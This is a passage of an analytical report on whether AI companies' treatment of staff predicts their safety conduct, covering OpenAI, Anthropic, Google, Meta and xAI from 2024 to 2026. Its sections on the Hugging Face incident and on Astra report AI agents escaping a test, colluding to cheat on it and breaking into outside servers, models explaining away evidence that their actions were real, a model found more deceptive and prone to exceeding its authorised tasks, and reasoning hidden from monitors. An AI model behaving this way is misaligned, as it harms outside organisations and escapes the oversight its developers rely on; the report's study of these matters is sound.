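These researchers measured what employees did and disclosed, and sometimes how safe the employees were. None of them measured whether a company tested its products properly, kept its promises to the public or told regulators the truth. Companies that treat their staff better won't necessarily treat outsiders better. deHaan and colleagues think employers improved working conditions because bad conditions put off applicants once staff could describe them. The same pressure would improve an AI company's testing only if the people it wants to hire care about testing. Some safety researchers do, but a company can also recruit people who don't.

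There is some evidence that companies change whom they hire when they lose the power to silence staff. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* covers more than 50,000 venture-backed US start-ups. After states weakened NDAs in sexual harassment cases, these companies hired about 8% fewer women. The drop was mainly among junior women and at small or male-dominated start-ups. An AI company that could no longer silence its researchers might fix the problems they complain about, or it might avoid hiring researchers who seem likely to complain.

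A direct test would need a law that freed staff to speak at some AI companies but not at others, and records of how each company tested its models and disclosed incidents. California's SB 53 is a poor candidate because it applied to the large developers at the same time, leaving few similar companies for comparison. Researchers could compare each company with its own earlier record, but they would have trouble separating the effect of the law's whistleblower protections from that of its testing and disclosure duties.

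## The record at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI is the easiest AI company to compare with its own earlier record because so many of its contracts, dismissals and safety incidents have become public since 2024. An evaluator can put them in date order and compare what outsiders knew at each point about how OpenAI treated its staff with how the company then behaved on safety. OpenAI disputes much of what its critics say about these episodes, and outsiders cannot settle every dispute.

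### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* the secret exit agreement that put departing OpenAI employees' vested equity at stake. The agreement banned signatories for life from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, though he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

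Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that his team was already rewriting the exit papers.

On 22 May Piper published a second report, based on company documents. The documents that set up the company holding employees' equity gave OpenAI broad power to cancel that equity or stop former employees from selling it. Altman signed them in April 2023, though he may not have known about these clauses, since executives often sign papers they have not read closely. Even so, the threat was in the company's formal documents, and in two cases OpenAI had given departing employees only seven days to sign. The day after the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement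 clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever took back anyone's vested equity, so Altman may well have been right that it never did. But the threat of losing equity could still have kept people quiet.

### Promises and testing

OpenAI's safety conduct came under criticism in the same week. In July 2023 the company had set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people, and had promised it 20% of the computing power secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company. The Next Web quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president,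 Greg Brockman, denied rushing products out and said they would accept later release dates if models weren't yet safe enough.

*Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised computing power. Altman said in August 2024 that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company. If so, OpenAI might have kept its promise, but outsiders cannot check without figures for how much computing power went to safety.

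In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that employees had complained that OpenAI fit its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before the model's release in May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster.

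Piper's first report on the exit agreements came after the hurried tests of GPT-4o, so it could not have helped anyone predict them. It could in principle have helped people predict the shorter tests of 2025, but by then the GPT-4o episode was a more direct warning.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing *The Information*, describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman.

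Aschenbrenner gave his own account on a podcast in June. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, a commentary critical of the company, treats it as one side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had checked a document about safety and security for sensitive material, then shown it to three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had earlier told board members that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that the company had told him this was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, led to his departure.

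*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology. Executives had told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably acting alone. The report made Aschenbrenner's worries about security look more reasonable, although it could not show why OpenAI dismissed him. It was also the first public evidence that the company might not disclose a security incident if it saw no duty to do so.

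### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came mostly from OpenAI. VentureBeat counts 11 current or former OpenAI researchers among its 13 signatories, with one current and one former member of Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

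- They would not enforce or agree to any ban on criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

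OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was essential. The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* questioned how specific the accusations were. Kokotajlo did make one specific accusation, telling *The New York Times* that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared. A former employee who had refused to sign a gag clause had therefore revealed an AI safety lapse that the companies had not disclosed.

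In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and had to give up any government whistleblower reward. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblowing policy protected employees' right to make these disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman to ask how the company protected whistleblowers.

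If the allegation is correct, these terms were worse for safety than the ban on public criticism, because they could keep warnings from regulators. But the complaint describes the contracts' wording, and there is no public example of the terms stopping a warning.

### Departures from the safety teams

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left, leaving about 16, down from 30. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about those risks. That month he and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They said the company's objections did not seem to be in good faith.

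OpenAI closed another safety team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 it disbanded the superalignment team's successor after 16 months, The Next Web reports. By August 2026 the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of AI safety teams had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

One would expect this if cautious people leave after losing arguments. But these employees left for different reasons, and other companies were competing to hire them. OpenAI also continued to employ people willing to object, as the events of September 2026 showed.

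### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the dismissal, wrote that she doubted the company could keep such content away from teenagers.

OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Landymore, in *Futurism*, found the episode suspicious but also reported the company's reply that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

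An evaluator should be slow to count this as retaliation. Safety and policy staff raise objections as part of their job, so almost anyone a company dismisses from those roles, for whatever reason, will have objected to something recently. To decide between the two accounts, an evaluator would need to see the complaint against Beiermeister and find out whether OpenAI treated similar complaints about other executives the same way.

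### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

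The harshest account of OpenAI's disclosure comes from three advocates, Koch and two co-authors, who write that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. More cases then emerged, including attacks on a German-language wiki, an Australian health insurance site and US government websites. They say that OpenAI kept at least one case quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

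OpenAI may have been slow partly because it did not know what its agents had done. It said they had probed the government sites without its knowledge, and Huo reports that it spent recent months reviewing the agents' activity and notifying the organisations affected. The review covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A company that wanted only to conceal the incidents would have little reason to search so thoroughly. A fair measure of OpenAI's candour would therefore start from the date it discovered each incident, but outsiders mostly lack those dates. The case in which it kept quiet for weeks counts more heavily against it if Koch and the co-authors are right that it already knew.

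### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood investigate the agents' behaviour, and the researchers published their report in late August. They took no payment. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including the raw text of the agents' reasoning, and spoke to OpenAI staff. AI companies do not usually give outsiders so much material about their own failures. Greenblatt called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

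The agreement with OpenAI also limited what the researchers could find. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. OpenAI later said in a conference presentation that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that they still had access to parts of its systems after 13 July. The researchers could examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated, but they could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

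OpenAI published its own technical report. The people whose findings it drew on did not see it in advance and had no mandate to check its claims. The public therefore still depends on OpenAI's account for the questions that matter most in judging the company's conduct, although OpenAI did volunteer some unflattering facts.

### A model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a dispute about whether people could still monitor its models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this text for signs of dangerous plans. *Chain-of-thought monitorability* is how well this works. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race towards models that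 nobody can monitor, and Koch and co-authors object that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. They know that the model is harder to monitor because OpenAI acknowledged it in published documentation, which counts in favour of the company's openness.

On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

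OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model is strong evidence of good conduct, because such a delay costs money and helps competitors. It also counts against the idea that OpenAI had already driven away everyone who might object. Public scrutiny was intense that month, so fear of another scandal may have influenced the decision, but the company found the problem through its own tests and its managers acted on the result.

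### The dismissals of October 2026

Days later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the *Journal* reported on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that used the term.

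The three gave different accounts of what the company told them:

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
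| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint of leaking company secrets | Senior people knew of and supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

In their 8 October letter about the fear among former colleagues, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about Astra's monitorability. They said the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo too, but OpenAI had never raised it with them. Their three main requests were that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, stop making its models harder to monitor, and let its researchers go on talking openly with outside experts.

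OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said in a statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Huo each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

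OpenAI has not published the evidence for its account. It may have good reasons, since details of a personnel investigation could expose confidential information or lead to a lawsuit. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot check the main point of disagreement. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say staff were still working out the rules during the investigation. A dated copy of the policy would do much to settle this, and an evaluator with access to the company could ask for one.

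The petition makes it unlikely that OpenAI dismissed people simply for having opinions about safety, since hundreds of its other employees had also expressed some. Korbak and Balesni stood out for how much they dealt with outside organisations. OpenAI might have been punishing that contact, or enforcing secrecy rules that such contact makes easy to break. Either way, staff who work with evaluators have reason to become more cautious, which could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI did not intend that.

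### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports his argument that OpenAI improves its safeguards by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures are growing as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe, and that he and his colleagues were too busy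 "sprinting" to consider large changes. OpenAI replied that it holds back models or pauses training when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security and its work with outside evaluators.

Robinson's essay is evidence about OpenAI's safety conduct more than about its treatment of staff. He complained of haste and inexperience, and TechCrunch reported no link between his departure and the dismissals, so an evaluator should not count his resignation as a case of a critic being punished. If anything, the essay suggests that one staff practice had improved, because an employee who left in early 2024 and signed the exit agreement would have risked his equity by publishing such an essay.

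### Access for evaluators after the dismissals

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. Their fear amounts to a forecast, made before the outcome was known, of how the company would treat outside evaluators, based partly on how it had treated its staff.

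The first part proved wrong on 16 November, when OpenAI announced agreements for staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to work inside the company as assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements include a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, and procedures for disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's internal alignment tests and publish the findings.

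The second part is harder to judge. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitment under a White House accord and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The access is therefore narrower than Altman promised, but in some ways broader than what METR and Redwood had in August, when they could examine one incident and almost nothing outside a single week. This is only a first phase, so OpenAI could still extend it.

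### What an observer could have forecast in May 2024

Suppose an evaluator at the end of May 2024 knew about the exit agreements, OpenAI's reversal and the dismissals for alleged leaks, but nothing about the company's safety work. The table compares what she might have expected with what happened, and lists more direct clues that were public then or soon after.

| Later event | Expected from staff practices alone? | More direct clue |
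|---|---|---|
| Shorter safety tests reported in 2025 | Slightly | Leike's criticism; hurried tests of GPT-4o |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | None |
| Slow disclosure of some agent incidents | Yes, to some extent | The undisclosed breach of 2023 |
| METR and Redwood admitted as investigators | No, rather the opposite | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved after alignment tests | No, rather the opposite | Altman and Brockman's statement on delaying releases |
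| Evaluators given less access than Altman promised | Slightly | The dispute over the 20% computing pledge |

An evaluator who judged OpenAI by its staff contracts would have made her best forecasts about disclosure. OpenAI had made former staff keep their gag clause secret, which showed that it would hide embarrassing information, and it later disclosed some incidents only after outsiders had found them. Even this success is modest, because many companies delay bad news and an evaluator who knew nothing about the contracts might have made the same forecast. In some cases, OpenAI may also not have known that there was anything to disclose.

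Knowing how OpenAI treated its staff would have added little, on testing and promises, to what Leike and others were already saying about its safety work. It also would not have helped anyone foresee the Hugging Face incident, which depended on the abilities of models that did not yet exist and on how the company secured its tests.

She would have erred most by treating the exit agreements as proof that OpenAI was careless in general. She would then have expected it to shut out investigators and release a model that failed its tests, and in August and September 2026 it did neither. OpenAI did again remove safety researchers who had dealt closely with outsiders. She could easily have forecast that from Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but she would have been using one staff practice to predict another.

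OpenAI's response to exposure may have been a better guide to how it would handle safety than its contracts were. In May 2024 it dropped its worst contract terms within a week of the first news report. In 2026 it disclosed the Hugging Face incident after Hugging Face had done so, and Altman promished access for evaluators after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. An evaluator who expected OpenAI to improve when outsiders were watching, and to move slowly otherwise, would have correctly predicted most of the events in the table. However, that rule is easy to find once the events are known, and someone who chose different events might find a different rule.

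## The records at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's record suggested that restrictive staff contracts predict slow disclosure and that a company behaves better when outsiders are watching. These rules have little value until someone tests them on other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all had public disputes with staff and have some public record on safety. For each, an evaluator can ask how the company treated its staff, how it behaved towards outsiders, and which came first. These histories are less detailed than OpenAI's, and some of the worst accusations come from lawsuits, where the complaint gives only one side.

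### Gag clauses and open dissent at Anthropic

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, used gag clauses even though many people regard it as the most cautious of the large developers. In July 2024, after an outside critic said that some former employees had signed secret non-disparagement agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in an online forum that Anthropic had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said the company had decided that this conflicted with its mission, had been removing the terms since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

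McCandlish at first said only that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden this. McCandlish then said that Anthropic did not deny having offered secret agreements and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

Anthropic had done part of what OpenAI did, and it admitted this publicly only after someone accused it. But according to McCandlish, it had never tied the clauses to vested equity, so employees who refused to sign lost only severance pay. It also began removing the terms about two weeks after *Vox* exposed OpenAI's, before anyone had publicly accused Anthropic.

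Since then, Anthropic's staff have criticised the company openly. Mrinank Sharma resigned from its safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril" (Fortune, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that people there really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this above 10% within a decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's view that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are more worried, according to Nolan.

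Hubinger and Marks both made these statements while working for Anthropic, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Most employers would hate that, but there is no public sign that Anthropic punished either of them. Outsiders would probably not notice a smaller bonus or a missed promotion, though.

Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about Anthropic than the publicity suggests. He left after only four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had no financial reason to protect the company. But he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the race would force it to do so later. He did not accuse the company of mistreating him.

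### Anthropic's promises and disclosures

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to imply that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, 19 months after renouncing its gag clauses. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

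In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they first reacted rather negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals did not meet similar standards. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. However, Williams and Freund point out that the company had let people believe the pause commitment was binding.

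Anthropic weakened an important promise after it had improved its staff contracts, which is evidence against a simple link between how a company treats its staff and whether it keeps its promises. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. These companies treat their staff quite differently, so their staff practices would not have helped predict which of them would weaken or drop its pledge.

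Anthropic's record on disclosure is better. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found three within a day, told its testing partner and the affected organisations three days after that, and published an account on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about them for some time.

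Anthropic took much longer to discover the incidents than to disclose them. The earliest of the three dated from April. Staff found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR's planned investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, found no other case as serious, and disclosed the fourth incident in September. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its own tests of a Claude model.

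In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it said this had been too generous, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Few companies volunteer this kind of correction, though METR's coming investigation gave Anthropic a reason to make it before someone else did.

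Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may examine records from before or after the incidents and talk to employees, and Anthropic will let those employees share confidential information. By comparison, OpenAI's first outside investigators worked mostly with data from a single week. Letting employees speak to METR is both a staff practice and a form of candour, so an evaluator should count it only once.

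In May, METR (2026) had already publicly criticised an Anthropic risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. After reading non-public material that Anthropic supplied, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This reflects poorly on the quality of Anthropic's risk assessment, though the company showed openness by sharing the material.

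Anthropic also plans to monitor its staff closely once its models can greatly accelerate research. It intends to log all critical development work and have AI check the logs for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. This fits the argument that careful companies may monitor more, though much depends on who is allowed to search the logs.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). In his essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its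 weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

A delay of this length risks Anthropic's lead when competitors are only months behind, so it is good evidence of caution. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of when it would otherwise have started. The delay also followed a summer of security incidents and a public outcry over Coxon's resignation, so it is hard to tell how much the company's tolerance of internal critics contributed to it.

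### Google's researchers and its safety reports

Google's best-known dispute with its researchers began in 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models, including their biases and energy use. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google said it was accepting her resignation. She says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work.

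In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google, like OpenAI in its 2026 dismissals, cited a breach of information rules that the public could not verify.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked authors in at least three cases not to show the company's technology in a negative light. Such a review can keep outsiders from learning about a fault even when everyone inside the company knows about it.

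Google's next major release, its first rival to ChatGPT, fits the idea that these events were a warning. According to Bloomberg, employees urged Google in early 2023 not to launch the product, called Bard, and the head of AI governance overruled a risk assessment by her own team. She disputed this, saying she had corrected mistakes in the assessment and added more risks. If Bloomberg's account is right, staff were not too afraid to object. Nearly 7,000 people saw an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless", and Google released it anyway. Competition with OpenAI explains the release better than warnings failing to reach Google's leaders.

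Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, according to Fortune. He also said then that Google had acted very responsibly. A researcher can therefore find a job restrictive without thinking the employer is careless, so a departure is not necessarily an accusation.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically important faced a six-month delay, and researchers said it was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look bad. The same month, *Business Insider* reported that some DeepMind staff in Britain had non-compete agreements, which bar them from joining a rival for a period after they leave, in some cases a year. DeepMind pays them during this period.

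These restrictions may affect safety differently from a gag clause. A non-compete agreement doesn't stop anyone from criticising the company. It might even keep a cautious researcher in her job for longer, because she cannot move directly to a competitor, but it also weakens her threat to leave, which may be her best way of influencing a decision. Limits on publication affect outsiders more directly, especially if they cover results about a model's faults. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities.

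At about the same time, Google was late with a safety report. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the *model card*, a summary of the model's abilities and test results, several weeks later. Google said the early version was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking an international commitment on transparency. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. But according to *Time*, Google DeepMind gave the institute access only after the release.

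Competition could easily explain both the tighter publication rules and the late report, which would fit the common-cause argument. An evaluator who learned of both in the same few weeks could not have used one to forecast the other.

Google's safety reporting has since improved. It published a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with extending its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Its treatment of staff has not improved as clearly, since employees in London were still objecting in 2026 to the clause that forbids them to criticise the company. Google's recent record therefore counts against a link between speech restrictions and poor safety reporting.

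Two recent employment cases against Google show why an evaluator should not treat a claim as a fact. An engineer of Palestinian heritage alleges that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes the allegation. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee in Britain, said Google had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's behaviour, but a judge heard the evidence and rejected all three of her claims. An evaluator who had counted her case as retaliation when newspapers first reported it would have had to remove it.

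### Meta and the people it tried to silence

Meta has gone further than the other three in enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta said she had broken the agreement she signed when she left, and it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. In 2026 her lawyer said he could not promote the book either.

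Meta deliberately invoked a clause from years earlier against a person making detailed allegations, including about its dealings with China. Meta says the book mixes old claims with false accusations. The book became a bestseller despite Meta's attempt to limit its publicity, but other former employees now know what Meta may do to them. US labour authorities had earlier ruled some of Meta's severance terms unlawfully broad, as the Future of Life Institute also records.

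Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers could freely access users' data, that this breached a privacy settlement with the government, and that Meta punished and then dismissed him for saying so. Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance and points out that a federal agency rejected his retaliation complaint. His claims about user data, if true, concern Meta's candour with a regulator, but the lawsuit does not prove them.

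In the same month, current and former researchers told Congress that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. They said its lawyers had shaped or blocked sensitive research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. One researcher described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. The researcher said his boss ordered the recording deleted. Meta called the overall account false and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022.

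If the researchers are right, Meta responded to one leak by discouraging research so that there would be less to leak. That would be worse for safety than enforcing a gag clause, which hides what a company knows from outsiders but still leaves managers with the information they need to fix the problem.

These disputes mostly concern social media and virtual reality, but some evidence concerns Meta's AI. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senior staff, including lawyers and the chief ethicist, had approved the guidelines, so it is hard to attribute the failure to employees being afraid to speak up.

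Meta's published plans for its most capable models have become fuller. The Future of Life Institute praises its latest safety framework for explaining in more detail how it identifies threats. Under this framework, Meta has promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, but it had not done so by June 2026. Meta's harsh treatment of critics was therefore a poor guide to how detailed its safety framework would be. It is too early to say whether it is also a poor guide to Meta's conduct, since a company can write a good framework without following it.

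### Monitoring and a dismissal at xAI

In July 2025, around the time xAI told its tutors to install monitoring software, Business Insider reported that the company had asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces for "Project Skippy". The videos were meant to help its Grok models learn to recognise emotions. Some employees worried about how the company might use their likenesses, because the consent form gave it permanent rights to the data. The Future of Life Institute says xAI had not publicly responded by the end of 2025.

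An evaluator can learn little about safety testing from either practice. They suggest that xAI put its need for data and control ahead of its staff's privacy, and a company with that attitude might also be careless with the public. But Meta also records some employees' screens for training data, and it has published a much fuller safety framework than xAI has.

Devin Kim's case is more relevant. In June 2026 Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders about Grok's risks and pushed for stronger safeguards. According to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), his concerns included security weaknesses and dangerous answers, and he was due to discuss some of them internally before he lost his job. The timing is suggestive, but these are allegations, and xAI had not answered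 them in detail when the lawsuit became public.

By then there was plenty of direct evidence about xAI's safety conduct. In May 2025 it missed its own deadline for finishing its safety framework. In July, Grok posted praise of Hitler on the social network X, and xAI launched Grok 4 the next day without a safety report, which followed in August. In early 2026 several governments investigated Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing models.

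xAI has also misdescribed itself to a court. In May 2025, in the lawsuit against OpenAI, it still claimed to be a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good. CNBC later reported that it had given up that status a year earlier. This could have been a lawyer's mistake, but it is at least as relevant to the company's candour as its monitoring software.

xAI is more open than most of its competitors in one respect. After two unauthorised changes to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, the company began publishing these prompts. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish theirs.

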